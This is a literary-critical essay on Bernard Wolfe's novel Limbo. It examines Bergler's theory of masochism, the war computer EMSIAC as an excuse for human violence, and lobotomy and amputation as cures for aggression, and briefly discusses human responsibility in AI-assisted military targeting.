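# Bernard Wolfe's "Limbo" on why people hand judgment and violence to machines

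## The novel and the theory of masochism behind it

The American writer Bernard Wolfe (1915–1985) published *Limbo*, a satirical science-fiction novel, in 1952. Most of the action takes place in 1990, in a country where men have their arms and legs cut off to prove their love of peace. Some years earlier, two opposing computers had directed a world war. Wolfe wanted to know why people would let a machine decide whom to kill and then call themselves its victims.

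Wolfe thought people hand judgment and violence to machines because they unconsciously want to suffer and want the suffering to be somebody else's fault. A computer that gives orders satisfies both wishes. Wolfe owed this idea to Edmund Bergler (1899–1962), a psychoanalyst who had fled Nazi Austria and settled in New York. Bergler held that everyone takes an unconscious pleasure in being refused, humiliated and defeated, which he called psychic masochism.

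The answer makes two claims, that people use machines to escape responsibility and that they do so out of masochism. The first may well be true without the second, because people could instead be motivated by fear of punishment or the convenience of letting something else decide. Wolfe preferred masochism to these more ordinary explanations because he believed Bergler, so it matters how good Bergler's theory is.

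Wolfe came to Bergler from revolutionary politics. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wolfe, Bernard*, he took a psychology degree at Yale in 1935 and served in Mexico as personal secretary to Leon Trotsky, the exiled Russian revolutionary. He held that post for eight months in 1937, and in 1950 he went into analysis with Bergler. Many radicals of his generation made a similar move. In a 1972 book on Wolfe, cited in Ryder's *EMSIAC Wars* (2020), Carolyn Geduld describes a "collective leap" from Marx to Freud among intellectuals disillusioned with Stalinism. Wolfe jokes about this in a passage of the novel that Laz (2012) quotes in *Bernard Wolfe's Limbo*. The hero imagines "Marx corrected by Freud", a society that gives to each according to "not his economic need but his masochistic need".

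### The plot

The hero, Martine, is a brain surgeon in the Third World War. Each side takes orders from its own computer, and both computers are called EMSIAC. Between operations Martine fills a notebook with bitter satire about the war, some of it mocking his bunkmate Helder, a fellow doctor who does not notice sarcasm. One of their patients is "Babyface", a wounded bomber pilot who has killed enormous numbers of people. On 19 October 1972 Martine deserts, leaving the notebook behind. He steals a plane, smashes the EMSIAC printer that is ordering him back, and escapes just before bombs hit his base.

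Martine lands on an uncharted island in the Indian Ocean and lives there for eighteen years with a woman named Ooda and their son, Rambo. The islanders dread violence and practise Mandunga, a ritual brain surgery meant to remove aggression. Martine takes over the operations, telling himself that patients will at least survive them. Then a party of athletes with artificial arms and legs, wearing clothes marked with the letter M, lands on what they call a training cruise. Martine decides to leave, partly because he fears they will expose him as a deserter.

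He finds that bombing has destroyed both coasts of the United States and that what remains is called the Inland Strip. A man's standing there depends on how many limbs he has given up. The movement behind this is Immob, short for "immobilization". Its founding text is Martine's own notebook, and the M on the athletes' clothes stands for his name. In the notebook he had proposed, in the spirit of Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, that people so keen on being maimed might volunteer for it and skip the war. Helder, believing him dead, published the notebook as a serious programme and became president because of it.

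Immob has replaced war with Olympic Games between the Inland Strip and the Eastern Union, the remains of the Soviet bloc. At the 1990 Games the Eastern team wins for the first time, and its athletes then open fire with guns built into their artificial arms. President Helder, who has been stockpiling weapons all along, strikes back at once. Martine finds Tom, his son from his first marriage and now a limbless Immob activist, terribly wounded in the street and shoots him. When Martine reaches Helder, Helder confesses to hypocrisy and warmongering.

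As a student, Helder raped a nurse, Rosemary, who then killed herself. Martine, the one character who sees through everybody's excuses, kept the secret and gave Helder a false alibi that saved him from prosecution. Babyface, whose real name is Theo, kills Helder and escapes with Martine to the island. There Rambo is calling for an end to the lobotomies and saying that people must learn to understand jokes.

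### Freud on aggression and masochism

Bergler built on Freud, who changed his mind about aggression more than once. In his early work, Freud treated it mainly as one component of the sexual instinct. From 1920 he attributed it to a separate death drive, which works towards destruction inside the organism and appears as aggression when it turns outwards. On this later view, people can be aggressive without provocation, and their aggression can turn back on them.

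Masochism puzzled Freud because it seemed to contradict the rule that people seek pleasure and avoid pain. The psychiatrist Richard von Krafft-Ebing had coined the word, after the novelist Leopold von Sacher-Masoch, for sexual pleasure in pain. *Psychotherapeutic Approaches to Masochism* (Cooper, 1993) explains that Freud also applied it to a condition in which sexual satisfaction usually plays no visible part. People with this "moral" masochism keep pursuing humiliating or self-defeating outcomes and seem to avoid chances of success. In "The Economic Problem of Masochism" (1924), Freud traced this to an unconscious need for punishment. He added that it hardly matters to such people whether the punishment comes from a person, an impersonal power or circumstances.

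That remark could apply to a machine, as could the definition in *Theory II*, a text from the Psychoanalytic Association of New York (PANY). *Theory II* defines the masochistic tendency as submission to an outside power that the person imagines as overwhelmingly strong. Its examples are another person, nature, God, the State and the past, to which Wolfe in effect added the computer.

*Civilization and Its Discontents* (1930), which Laz counts among Wolfe's sources, extends the argument to whole societies. Freud argued that people can live together only if they hold back their aggression, but that this aggression does not disappear. The superego, his name for the part of the mind that acts as conscience, turns it against the self, and the person feels it as guilt. A society that forbids violence therefore leads its members to punish themselves.

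### Bergler's theory

Freud's moral masochist has a guilty conscience, which a child acquires from its parents over several years. Bergler looked for the cause of masochism in the first months of life, when an infant deals mainly with the person who feeds it.

Bergler supposed that the infant believes itself omnipotent. It does not know that someone else brings the milk, so it takes whatever it gets as its own doing. *Completing The Process* quotes his phrase for this, the child's "original and indestructible megalomania". Then the milk comes late, or the mother leaves the room, or weaning begins. Because the infant thinks it controls the world, it feels insulted as well as uncomfortable, and it becomes furious. But it cannot walk or hit effectively, and it depends entirely on the person it is angry with. It attributes some of its rage to its parents, who then seem crueller than they are,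 and the rest turns back on the child.

In Bergler's last step, the child learns to enjoy the displeasure because it can neither prevent nor avenge it. According to Cooper, a New York psychiatrist who adapted his own model of masochism from Bergler's, this lets the child tell itself that it made the parent refuse, and that the parent cannot really hurt it because it likes being hurt. Both claims preserve its belief in its own omnipotence. They also leave the masochist with what Cooper calls a double fantasy, in which he secretly controls the people who mistreat him and is also their innocent victim.

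The people in Wolfe's novel make the thing that torments them and complain that it was done to them. Bergler's theory suits this subject because it offers an account of how someone could do both without noticing the contradiction.

Bergler thought that in adults the childhood solution becomes a habit, which he named "injustice collecting". Cooper gives a deliberately trivial example. A man tells his wife he does not know when he will be home, then comes back earlier than usual and is disappointed to find her out. On Bergler's reading, he has, without knowing it, arranged a refusal, or at least seized on an ordinary frustration and taken it personally. When his wife returns half an hour later, he berates her. She feels unjustly accused and gets angry in turn, and the evening is ruined. His reward is the self-pity he feels as he spends the rest of it moping about how he could have made such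 a bad marriage.

Bergler called the anger in the middle of the story pseudo-aggression. Tutt (2021), in *Pseudo aggression, Contradiction, Ideology*, describes it as aggression that is "fundamentally fictional". The husband does feel angry, but he isn't trying to get anything from his wife. On this theory, his anger is meant for his own conscience, which suspects him of having wanted the disappointment and, worse, enjoyed it. Cooper puts the plea into words: "Look how furious I am at my enemies." The anger can serve this purpose even if it gets him nothing, and Cooper observes that it often comes at the wrong moment or in the wrong amount and so leads to further defeats.

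Bergler drew this theory from individual patients, whereas Wolfe applied it to armies and nations. Wolfe could do so because Bergler insisted that psychic masochism is universal, and if everyone has it, a society's institutions might serve it too. Tutt also extends the theory to societies, using pseudo-aggression to explain how they avoid facing their real conflicts. Cooper's universal claim is much weaker. He says that all of us collect injustices now and then, but the masochist makes it a life's work. This version is easier to believe, but it supports Wolfe less because an occasional habit does little to explain a world war.

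### How far Wolfe meant it

The evidence suggests that Wolfe meant the psychoanalysis in *Limbo* seriously, even though the book is full of puns and its plot depends on a man who takes a joke literally. In an afterword, "Author's Notes and Warnings", Wolfe lists works that influenced him, including *Cybernetics* (1948), the mathematician Norbert Wiener's founding study of control and communication in animals and machines. For the psychology, a reader's review on the Italian site DeBaser names Bergler's *The Battle of the Conscience*, *The Basic Neurosis* and *Neurotic Counterfeit-Sex*, as well as Theodor Reik's *Masochism in Modern Man* and works by Freud and Georg Groddeck. The Spectator's review, *Such People in It* (1953), also traced Wolfe's ideas mostly to Wiener and Bergler.

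Wolfe called the novel a "grab bag of ideas", which suggests he was not a strict follower of Bergler. But he had been Bergler's patient only two years earlier, and he was still using the theory outside science fiction at the end of the decade. In *The Great Prince Died* (1959), his novel about the murder of Trotsky, the old revolutionary's guilt over the crushing of the Kronstadt rebellion becomes a masochistic wish to die, which displeased Trotsky's followers.

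Wolfe also accepted Bergler's opinions about women, including the doctrine that only one kind of female orgasm is normal. Martine acts on this doctrine in a rape scene that Wolfe writes as though the victim came to enjoy it. Ryder, who thinks the book is important, complains of its "rampant misogyny" and suspects that this, along with the book's length and heavy use of Bergler's ideas, helps explain why critics have neglected it.

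### The standing of the theory

Bergler drew his evidence from his patients, and his 25 books and 273 articles came largely out of his clinical practice. He found psychic masochism beneath whatever trouble patients brought him, including gambling, unhappy marriages and writer's block, a term he coined. He considered it a strength that he found the same cause every time. In a passage that Stewart (1999) quotes in *Bergler's Basic Neurosis*, he compares people who classify neuroses to scholars who describe the shapes that wind gives to desert sand and forget that it is all sand.

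The sameness of Bergler's findings can also count against him. A hostile critic pointed out in 1950 that private therapy like his had no objective controls and gave the analyst unlimited opportunities for suggestion and selection. The critic was therefore not surprised that, after a year and a half of treatment, Bergler's writers all showed the same passive masochism behind the same five layers of defence. *Time*, reviewing *The Writer and Psychoanalysis*, likened his claim to cure nearly 100 per cent of blocked writers to the advertising of old sure-cure remedies. Without a comparison group, or an observer who did not already hold the theory, nobody could tell whether Bergler was discovering masochism in his patients or teaching them to find it in themselves.

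Ryder considers the theory long discredited and links its fall to the general decline of Neo-Freudian thought in universities. Bergler's other views hastened the theory's fall. He spent much of the 1950s arguing that homosexuality was a curable illness, and late in his life many fellow analysts found him an embarrassment.

Part of his description survived in psychiatry for a while. In 1987 the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-III-R, listed "self-defeating personality disorder" in its appendix as a proposal needing further study. The diagnosis required at least five of eight signs, among them choosing people who disappoint, rejecting help, and provoking anger and then feeling hurt by it. Feminist clinicians objected that courts and therapists would use the label to blame women for men's violence, and the criteria excluded behaviour that occurs only in response to abuse.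 Cooper, writing while the proposal was still open, held that Bergler's pattern fitted these patients exactly. A less favourable research review, which he cites, found that the condition was fairly common but overlapped heavily with other personality disorders. *Masochism Revisited* notes that the next edition dropped the diagnosis.

The theory also has a logical problem that more case histories would not solve. Suppose an analyst tells the disappointed husband that he wanted his wife to be out. The analyst can take agreement as confirmation, but can also take a protest as confirmation, since a man who had to convince his conscience of his innocence would protest. The philosopher Karl Popper made this complaint about psychoanalysis in general. Freud had already addressed it in "Constructions in Analysis" (1937), where he repeated a critic's summary, "heads I win, tails you lose," and answered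 that an analyst should take neither a yes nor a no at face value but wait for indirect signs, such as new memories.

This answer works less well for Bergler, whose theory fixes the meaning of indignation in advance. He was also willing to treat his opponents like his patients. In a 1948 attack on the sex researcher Alfred Kinsey, he wrote that disparaging remarks about psychoanalysis were "mainly based on ignorance or resistance, or both".

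Part of the theory can be checked, as another of Cooper's cases shows. A law firm repeatedly warns one of its lawyers about late briefs, then pays him a smaller bonus than some of his colleagues. He storms in to see the senior partner, resigns on the spot during a recession, and sinks into self-pity over his bad luck. Anyone in the office could confirm that he had brought the trouble on himself and blamed others for it. They couldn't confirm that he wanted the trouble, because disorganization and a bad temper would have produced the same result. Wolfe has the same problem with the soldiers of *Limbo*. He can show them obeying the machine and cursing it, but he has only Bergler's word that they wish to suffer.

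## The war computer as an alibi

EMSIAC, the computer that the soldiers of *Limbo* obey and curse, began as a chess player. Its name echoes ENIAC, the American military computer that the public first saw in 1946. According to Martine's notebook, "games specialists" turned ENIAC into a chess champion, moved on from chess strategy to military strategy, and had solved the problem by the mid-1960s. Martine's unit is now somewhere in Africa, with EMSIAC "batting out instructions to us on the ticker tape". On the other side of the world, a second EMSIAC sends orders to every enemy unit.

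Each machine does only one thing well, which is to plan against an opponent whose "statistical preferences and revulsions" resemble its own. Its designers built it "to play a two-handed game, not solitaire", so they made no provision for the opponent's disappearance. When one EMSIAC goes out of action, the other therefore stops too. The people of the novel treat this limited device as an all-powerful master. Wolfe could find this image in the popular press. Ryder points to a *Time* cover of January 1950 that showed a computer as a naval officer, reading ticker tape and handing out commands.

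### The machine in "Self Portrait"

The war computer first appears in Wolfe's *Self Portrait*, a 1951 short story in *Galaxy Science Fiction*. The story is the diary of Oliver Parks, an engineer who arrives at a government institute in Princeton in October 1959 to design artificial legs. He would rather be in MS, the institute's secret department, where his old rival Len Ellsom works on what turns out to be military strategy.

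Ellsom, drunk one night, tells him about it. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had analysed games such as poker and chess. Norbert Wiener then suggested that someone could build a machine to play better than average chess, and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs set out to build one. These were real people, but Wolfe invented what follows. In 1955 the machine plays the world champion for four hours and wins every game, while senior officers from Washington look on. The officers see war as the most complicated game, too complicated by now for "any number of human brains". They order a machine that will take in reports from every front and send instructions to every unit.

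Ellsom has been drinking ever since the chess match. It terrifies him that his brain "has given birth to a brain" that can do what his own cannot. Parks tells him to be proud, because whatever the machine does, "it's only an extension of you". Parks means this as praise, but in *Limbo* Wolfe makes the same point as an accusation that the machine and its killing are both extensions of the people who built it.

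Ellsom's friend Steve Lundy, a well-read drifter who fought in the Spanish Civil War, calls the machine Emsiac. He proposes that when two countries reach the brink of war, each should hold a ceremony with speeches and dancing, and then have its scientists drop all its nuclear bombs on its own Emsiac. Lundy calls this International Mushroom Day. After the ceremony, the scientists would go straight back to work on another Emsiac. Parks misses this joke and objects that a country could hide a second machine and some spare bombs.

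The steamroller also comes from the story. Kujack, who lost both legs to a land mine in Korea and now tests Parks's artificial ones, decides with Ellsom that war is a steamroller because the people it flattens have no say. A man injured by a land mine can't choose which limb he loses, so, Kujack says, he "can feel victimized, full of self-pity". The two propose a war in which volunteers supply all the injuries, the joke that Helder takes seriously in the novel.

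Security agents arrest Ellsom and Lundy for discussing the secret project, and Parks gives evidence against Ellsom. "What could I do?" he writes, and complains that Ellsom was inconsiderate to put him "in this ethical spot". Within a month he is asking for a job in MS. The review site SFF Remembrance sums up the ending as "The conformist lives happily ever after". Parks finds an excuse for what he did, as the soldiers of *Limbo* do, but he wants a promotion and shows no sign of wanting to suffer. Wolfe was in analysis with Bergler by 1950, so he presumably knew Bergler's theory when he created Parks.

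Ellsom fits Bergler's theory better. He helps build the thing he dreads, stays on the project for years while making bitter jokes about it, and then reveals its secrets to a man he has just mocked for "wearing your loyalty oath on your sleeve". A Berglerian would say that he arranged his own arrest, but he may simply have been drunk and ashamed of his work.

### Why Martine writes "robbed"

*Limbo* turns the jokes into an argument. In a notebook passage that Ryder quotes (Gollancz edition, pp. 194–195), Martine writes that technology has succeeded in "converting the outside world into a very real steamroller". This steamroller consists of robotized industry, culture and war, and EMSIAC, "the epitome of menace", rules over it all. EMSIAC has "robbed" man of his decision and "made" him a slave of his destiny. Martine concludes that man had to invent it so that he "could go on feeling sorry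 for himself".

Martine puts "robbed" and "made" in quotation marks because he is repeating an excuse he does not believe. He is accusing people of handing EMSIAC the power to make their decisions and then calling it theft. Helder, as Ryder observes, overlooks the marks. He therefore mistakes a satire on self-pity for a sincere complaint that EMSIAC took that power away. A man with that complaint will look for protection from machines, whereas Martine thinks he should examine his own motives.

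Martine also says in the passage that man could "go on" feeling sorry for himself, so the self-pity is older than the computer. He calls the steamroller "very real". In the psychoanalytic definition, the masochist submits to an outside power he imagines to be overwhelmingly strong. Once engineers have built such a power, he no longer has to imagine it, and his complaint becomes much harder to dismiss.

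This fits the pattern that Bergler found in his patients, who provoked a refusal, raged at it and then enjoyed their self-pity. The people in *Limbo* build themselves a master, protest against it without doing anything that would stop it, and then enjoy being its victims. Bergler called this kind of protest pseudo-aggression. The words "robbed" and "made" are part of it. On Bergler's theory, the speaker uses them to plead with his own conscience, which suspects him of having wanted a master all along.

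Bergler, however, was describing one person, such as the husband who provokes a quarrel and then mopes about it. In a war, specialists build the machine, pilots obey it, and the dead include many people, children among them, who did neither. Martine avoids this problem by writing about "man", as though humanity were a single patient. But someone who complains that bombs are falling on his house is not collecting injustices.

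### Babyface and Martine

The argument is stronger for Babyface, the bomber pilot, who kills on EMSIAC's printed orders and also suffers from the war. Everyone involved in one of his raids can pass responsibility to someone or something else. A government gave the computer command of its forces. The designers decided what would count as a good move. EMSIAC calculated the target, and Babyface flew to it and dropped the bombs.

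With his orders on the tape, Babyface did not have to decide which place to destroy or whether destroying it was worth the deaths. The order may have been easier to obey because it came from a calculator. A pilot can suspect a general of cruelty or ambition, but a printed order looks like the answer to a sum, and refusing it can seem like a mistake in arithmetic. Babyface still had to fly the plane himself, and he could have turned it round.

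When Babyface is badly wounded, Martine operates on him. Martine writes that at such a time "a man needs some living thing to blame", and so he would be the pilot's "personal EMSIAC for the moment". Martine did not injure Babyface and is trying to save his life, but he is close at hand and has power over a helpless man, which seems to be all the role requires. The word "living" matters too, because a computer cannot feel guilty or ashamed and so makes an unsatisfying target for anger. Ryder argues that people must give the machine human qualities before they can blame it, and Martine offers himself as a target who already has those qualities.

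Babyface's self-pity is weak evidence about pilots, even inside the novel. Griffin (2019), in *Limbo by Bernard Wolfe*, describes the notebook as an imaginary conversation between Martine and the maimed pilot, so the self-pity is what Martine, a satirist sick of the war, thought such a man must feel.

Martine's own desertion is a stronger argument. He calls it the day his "unrobotized side" said no. EMSIAC could print an order to come back, but it could not turn his plane. His desertion is at least one example to support his claim that the machine "made" nobody do anything. It also casts doubt on Babyface's excuse, since Babyface had a plane too.

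This does not mean that everyone could have done the same. Martine only just escaped the air raid, and eighteen years later he still feared exposure. Before he left, he had spent the war repairing soldiers so that they could go back to it. He refused late, suffered for it, and needed a good deal of luck. His case shows that a soldier could refuse, but it is little help in judging how much blame the others deserve for not refusing.

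### Scapegoats and operators

Ryder sees the two EMSIACs as scapegoats for people who obey as mechanically as computers do. He borrows from the French theorist René Girard, who argued in *Violence and the Sacred* (1972) that a community protects its own members by turning its violence on a sacrificial substitute. The substitute has to resemble the people it stands in for, and those taking part must not fully understand what they are doing. Martine, unlike everyone else in the war, does understand.

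Girard's theory explains the blame without appealing to masochism, but it doesn't fit the novel exactly. Girard's victim dies to spare other people, whereas in *Limbo* the survivors blame the computer only after vast numbers of people have died.

Ryder also doubts that the war makes sense. He objects that real wars are not fought between equal sides on equal terms. If one side lost its EMSIAC, the other should win, because its enemy could no longer fight without instructions. He asks why two supposedly all-knowing machines did nothing to protect themselves, how a single desertion could begin their downfall, and why, if it was so easy, nobody had done it before. He allows that Wolfe may have planted these flaws on purpose, and remarks that the computers almost seem to want to die, like their masochistic makers.

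That last idea is ingenious, but it gives the machines a wish that the novel is trying to trace to people. The plot hole may serve Wolfe better if its explanation is human. When their computer stopped, the officers on the surviving side could have picked up a telephone and carried on with the war. Perhaps they didn't because they had lost the habit of deciding anything. And if one man's refusal could start to bring the system down, then the system had depended on obedience.

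Ryder then applies the novel to drones. In *Limbo* people blame the computer for what they did, whereas drone operators, Ryder writes, "serve as human alibis for the machines". Armed forces insist on keeping a human "in the loop" to oversee the strike and accept responsibility for it. But that person also works under orders, in an organisation that has few measures of success apart from hours logged and targets killed, all of which encourages the operator to agree with the computer.

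A machine does not need an alibi, however, because nobody can put it on trial. The alibi benefits the commanders and officials who set up the system, whether the public blames the software or the operator. The drone case is therefore less of a reversal than Ryder suggests.

On 28 February 2026, an American strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The strike has led to a dispute of this kind. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that analysts had missed public evidence of the school. By October, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026), Bloomberg's sources were describing outdated records, a targeting program called Maven that recommended the site, and staff who trusted Maven too much. The Pentagon had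 still not released its findings on 26 November, when *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cited press reports that blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

### Ordinary reasons to obey

People can trust a machine too much without any wish to suffer, because they misjudge the task. The officers in "Self Portrait" have just watched a computer beat the best chess player in the world, and they mistakenly think that war is a kind of chess. If it were, they would be right to take the computer's advice, and a pilot who overruled it would probably do worse.

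Soldiers have other reasons to obey. Ryder notes that a soldier who breaks orders may face a court martial or even death. He also cites the law professor Geoffrey Corn, who says armies train soldiers so that even their independent judgement serves the commander's aims. Wolfe himself supplies an ordinary motive for building an EMSIAC. Lundy assumes every industrial nation is working on one, as they did on the atom bomb, and no government would want to be the only one without it.

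Even the self-pity has a simpler explanation than Wolfe's. A man who has killed a great many people has good reason to say that a machine made him do it, because it is easier to see himself as a victim than as a murderer. On this account, people want victory or safety, the suffering is an unwanted result, and they blame the machine to hide their part in it. In Wolfe's account, people want the suffering and blame the machine to hide that they want it. Babyface's behavior fits both explanations, since he would obey the same orders and make the same complaints in either case.

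Masochism would also explain why people might do it all again. Fear and misplaced trust ought to wear off once both computers have failed and most of the world is in ruins. But if people secretly want a steamroller, they will replace the one they have lost, like Lundy's scientists going back to work after Mushroom Day. The survivors in *Limbo* do find a replacement, but Wolfe wrote the plot to fit the theory, so it can only illustrate what he believed.

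The theory explains Martine less well. If everyone is a psychic masochist, masochism cannot explain why he refused to go on while Babyface went on. Wolfe's answer is self-knowledge. According to Griffin, Martine decides at the end of the novel that only self-knowledge and force of will can keep the masochistic impulse in check. But he already had a good deal of self-knowledge when he deserted, and had just written it down in a notebook. It led him to leave the base, but it did not stop him from soon operating on healthy brains on the island and telling himself that the patients were better off with him than without him.

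## Lobotomy and amputation as cures for aggression

The Mandunji, the islanders who practise Mandunga, have a history of persecution and flight, according to Laz. Hayles (1999) explains in *How We Became Posthuman* that they operate on antisocial people to quiet their "tonus", or tension. Readers in 1952 would have recognised the operation, because surgeons had been treating mental illness since the 1930s by severing most of the connections to and from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

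Martine agrees to improve Mandunga because the islanders will operate with or without him, and their patients die of infections and botched cuts. Ryder adds that Martine's skill secures him a place in the community. Martine also uses the patients to map which parts of the brain do what. Saving people who would otherwise die is a respectable reason to operate, but making the custom safer also makes it easier to continue, and the custom keeps supplying him with brains to study.

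### What Martine finds

Martine cannot separate some traits, however deeply he cuts. When he removes aggression, erotic feeling goes too, and when he removes violence, creativity goes with it. Figureable's *Wolfe’s Limbo. On Amputation as a Path to Pacifism* quotes a passage in which he curses these "Siamese twins" after an operation. "I've cut out the aggression, I've cut out the orgasm," he tells himself, and apologises to the patient, Moaga.

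He derives a theory of human nature from results like this. If destructive and creative impulses always disappear together, he reasons, they must be two sides of one thing. A human being is therefore creative-destructive and peaceful-aggressive, and nobody can cut the hyphen and keep only the half he likes. On this view Mandunga cannot produce a peaceful person, because it weakens all of a person's impulses together.

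The inference goes further than the evidence. A workman who cuts a cable and silences both the telephone and the television has not shown that they are the same thing. Martine may have found that aggression and desire depend on the same tissue, or on neighbouring tissue, or only that his knife is too coarse. Wolfe also made up the results. Still, the case against Mandunga requires only that nobody on the island knows how to remove aggression by itself. If the islanders go ahead, they will destroy things they meant to keep.

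Wolfe could have found objections to lobotomy in Norbert Wiener, who criticised it in *Cybernetics* and again in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). In *Cybernetics* Wiener suggested that the operation was popular partly because it made patients easier to look after, and remarked that killing them would make it easier still. His view was unusual. In a passage that Schultz (1999) posted to a mailing list, Hayles notes that the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie and many others were endorsing lobotomy at the time. Wiener's complaint also applies to Mandunga, since docile patients are easier for their neighbours to live with.

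Wiener also wrote a short story about lobotomy, "The Brain", in which a surgeon operates on the gangster who killed his wife and secretly damages the man's brain in revenge. The police later catch the gangster because he has become stupid. Hayles dates the story to 1950 and thinks Wolfe may have known it. But The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wiener, Norbert* gives its first publication as April 1952, the year *Limbo* came out, so Wolfe probably had not read it when he invented Mandunga.

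### The joke and the movement

Martine had amputated many limbs by the time he wrote the notebook that became the scripture of Immob. People called the men who lost them "clipped", which he thought a "sorehead word", because a man who says he was clipped is complaining that somebody did it to him. A "voluntary amputee", or vol-amp, would have no such complaint. So Martine proposes a war in which "all the casualties volunteered for their wounds". Some people, he writes, have "a special taste for suffering" and should get most of it. If they volunteered, everyone else could keep their arms and legs. He also suggests a few slogans, including one about disarmament "being impossible with arms around".

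Helder turned this joke into a programme for whole nations. The Eastern Union adopted Immob too, although the pun on "arms" doesn't work in Russian. In the joke, only people who enjoy suffering give up their limbs, but under Immob men do it to get ahead. Ryder quotes Wolfe's pun that "a man with his own legs had no footing". Hayles describes janitors who have lost one limb and ambitious executives who have lost all four, while women and black people keep all their limbs and remain low in rank.

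This makes Immob a poor demonstration of masochism. A man who trades a leg for a promotion may want only the promotion, like Parks in "Self Portrait". In Wolfe's theory, the wish to suffer underlies the ambition, but the vol-amps would behave the same way without that wish.

### How the cure restores the danger

Men without limbs had nothing to do all day and grew restless. The majority party, the Pro-pros, therefore approved artificial arms and legs that snap into permanent sockets in the stumps. Their opponents, the Anti-pros, think this betrays the purpose of amputation and go without artificial limbs.

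The Pro-pros defend prosthetic limbs with an argument about freedom. One of their speakers says that a man who cannot move is "all amp and no vol", because he keeps the peace only because he has no choice. If he can put his arms on and take them off, his pacifism becomes voluntary again. The argument has some merit, since we don't credit a man in a coma with restraint. But if peacefulness counts only in someone who could fight, Immob had no reason to cut off his arms.

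The new limbs are also far stronger than the old ones. They run on atomic power, and a high jumper at the Games clears two hundred feet. The sockets that Immob puts in place of a man's arms can hold weapons and other equipment as well as artificial arms. The athletes who land on Martine's island wear flamethrowers to burn the vegetation in their way and rotors that let them fly like helicopters.

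Both countries need columbium, a rare metal now called niobium, to make these limbs. The athletes who were supposedly on a training cruise were apparently prospecting for it. The Eastern Union accuses the Inland Strip of trying to hoard the world's supply, so the limbs give two pacifist nations a reason to fight.

The Olympic Games test which side has the better military technology, because an athlete with artificial legs jumps as high as his engineers can make him jump. The Games are therefore not a harmless outlet for the rivalry. The winners customarily share their designs with the losers, but after the East wins in 1990, the Union's leader, Vishinu, breaks this custom. He argues that the Strip has always assumed the best engineers deserve the most columbium, so his country should have all of it. At his signal, the athletes start shooting at the stand where the Strip's officials sit.

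Laz treats Immob as no better than lobotomy, since both destroy part of a person's humanity to remove the bad part. But Mandunga, the lobotomy, does make people less aggressive, though it harms them terribly, whereas Immob leaves the aggression alone and removes the limbs, which engineers can replace. Masochism has little to do with Immob's failure. Two governments that distrust each other, a scarce metal and a technology with obvious military uses would be enough to start a war between people who had no wish to suffer.

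### The man in the basket

The masochistic reading fits the Anti-pros better. When Martine first sees some of them, he takes them for dolls, because they lie under blue silk-edged baby blankets with only their heads showing. Later he finds a row of eighteen or twenty baby carriages on a porch, each holding a grown man. Women who have kept their limbs look after them. Martine's son Tom is one of these men, and spends his days in his basket, preaching amputation through a microphone.

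Martine's explanation, which Hayles traces to Bergler's work on narcissism, begins with the infant's outrage at learning that the person who feeds it is not part of itself. A man who gives up his limbs can go back to the time before that discovery, with other people again bringing him whatever he needs. Nobody expects him to do anything, so nobody can blame him for what he does.

EMSIAC and amputation each let a man give up one of the two things that make him answerable for an act, his judgment and his ability to act. Babyface, the bomber pilot, gave up his judgment to EMSIAC and could say that he only carried out a decision. Tom, the man in the basket, gave up his hands. He can hold any opinion he likes about the war and broadcast it to passers-by, but he can always say that there was nothing he could do.

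The man in the basket is less clearly a masochist in Bergler's sense. Bergler's patients sought refusal, but this man has arranged to receive constant care. They also needed someone to blame, and a man who volunteers for the operation can blame only himself. Wolfe could reply that the vol-amps can still claim that machines drove them to it. Immob's emblem shows a man under a steamroller, which stands for the technology that preceded the movement.

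A vol-amp can also be seen more generously. A drinker who pours his whisky down the sink is taking responsibility, because he knows what he will do if he keeps it. A man who has bombed cities might distrust his hands for the same reason. Wolfe's explanation is tempting because the vol-amp sacrifices part of his body, while the drinker gives up only his whisky. But the early vol-amps had just lived through the destruction of most of the world, and frightened people often accept drastic remedies.

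By the end of the novel, in Griffin's summary, Martine has decided that lobotomy and amputation are themselves the worst form of masochism. This seems wrong for Mandunga, because the islanders who want a quiet life are not the ones who lose part of their brains, unless one treats the whole community as a single patient, as Martine does when he writes about "man".

### Hayles on mothers and women

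Wolfe traces the wish to be helpless to the infant's anger at its mother. Hayles's main criticism of *Limbo* is that he then holds the mother responsible for everything that follows. In his account, she either wounds her son by withdrawing from him or engulfs him, and she is at fault either way. When the son grows up to be violent, Wolfe treats his violence as a response to what a woman did to him when he was too small to defend himself.

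One of the book's drawings shows the accusation at its crudest. A naked woman with artificial legs growing out of her nipples points a huge hypodermic needle at a limbless man in a nappy, whose mouth is open as if to scream. The text names Rosemary, the nurse whom Helder raped, just before the drawing. Hayles takes the woman to be her, which would mean that Wolfe has drawn the victim as the attacker.

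Hayles finds the same reversal in the way Wolfe writes about sex. Women under Immob refuse to sleep with men who are wearing their artificial limbs, which tend to go out of control at moments of tension and smash whatever is nearby. The men therefore take the limbs off and lie still while the women take charge. Martine finds this obscene, though it sounds like a sensible precaution. After Neen, an artist from the Eastern Union, seduces him in this way, he rapes her in revenge and to reassure himself that she has not unmanned him. Wolfe writes the rape as though she enjoyed it.

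Martine also thinks that every woman he has slept with, except Ooda, is frigid, and it never occurs to him that the trouble might be his. Hayles reads the rape of Neen as an expression of Wolfe's own views, which she calls "Neolithic even by the standards of the 1950s", and does not think that he is exposing his hero's blindness. Martine's narration presents women as provoking sexual violence even when they are its victims.

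Wolfe writes differently about Rosemary. Helder raped her after taking her to a college peace rally, where he had given a fiery speech. Wolfe presents the rape as a crime that exposes the pacifist as a violent man. Wolfe apparently did not see that the same judgment applies to what Martine does to Neen.

Hayles calls the book both frustrating and brilliant. She notices that Wolfe wavers over who is to blame for the amputees living in baskets. Sometimes women seem to be swallowing men up, and sometimes the men seem to be forcing women into a nursing job they would rather escape. The second version is more plausible, since the men volunteered for amputation and the women have to feed them.

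The claim that people use machines to escape responsibility doesn't depend on any of this. Babyface can hide behind his orders whatever his mother was like. Bergler's theory of masochism would partly hold too, because an infant could rage at a father or a nurse who was late with the milk. But the idea that women are responsible for what men do has to be dropped.

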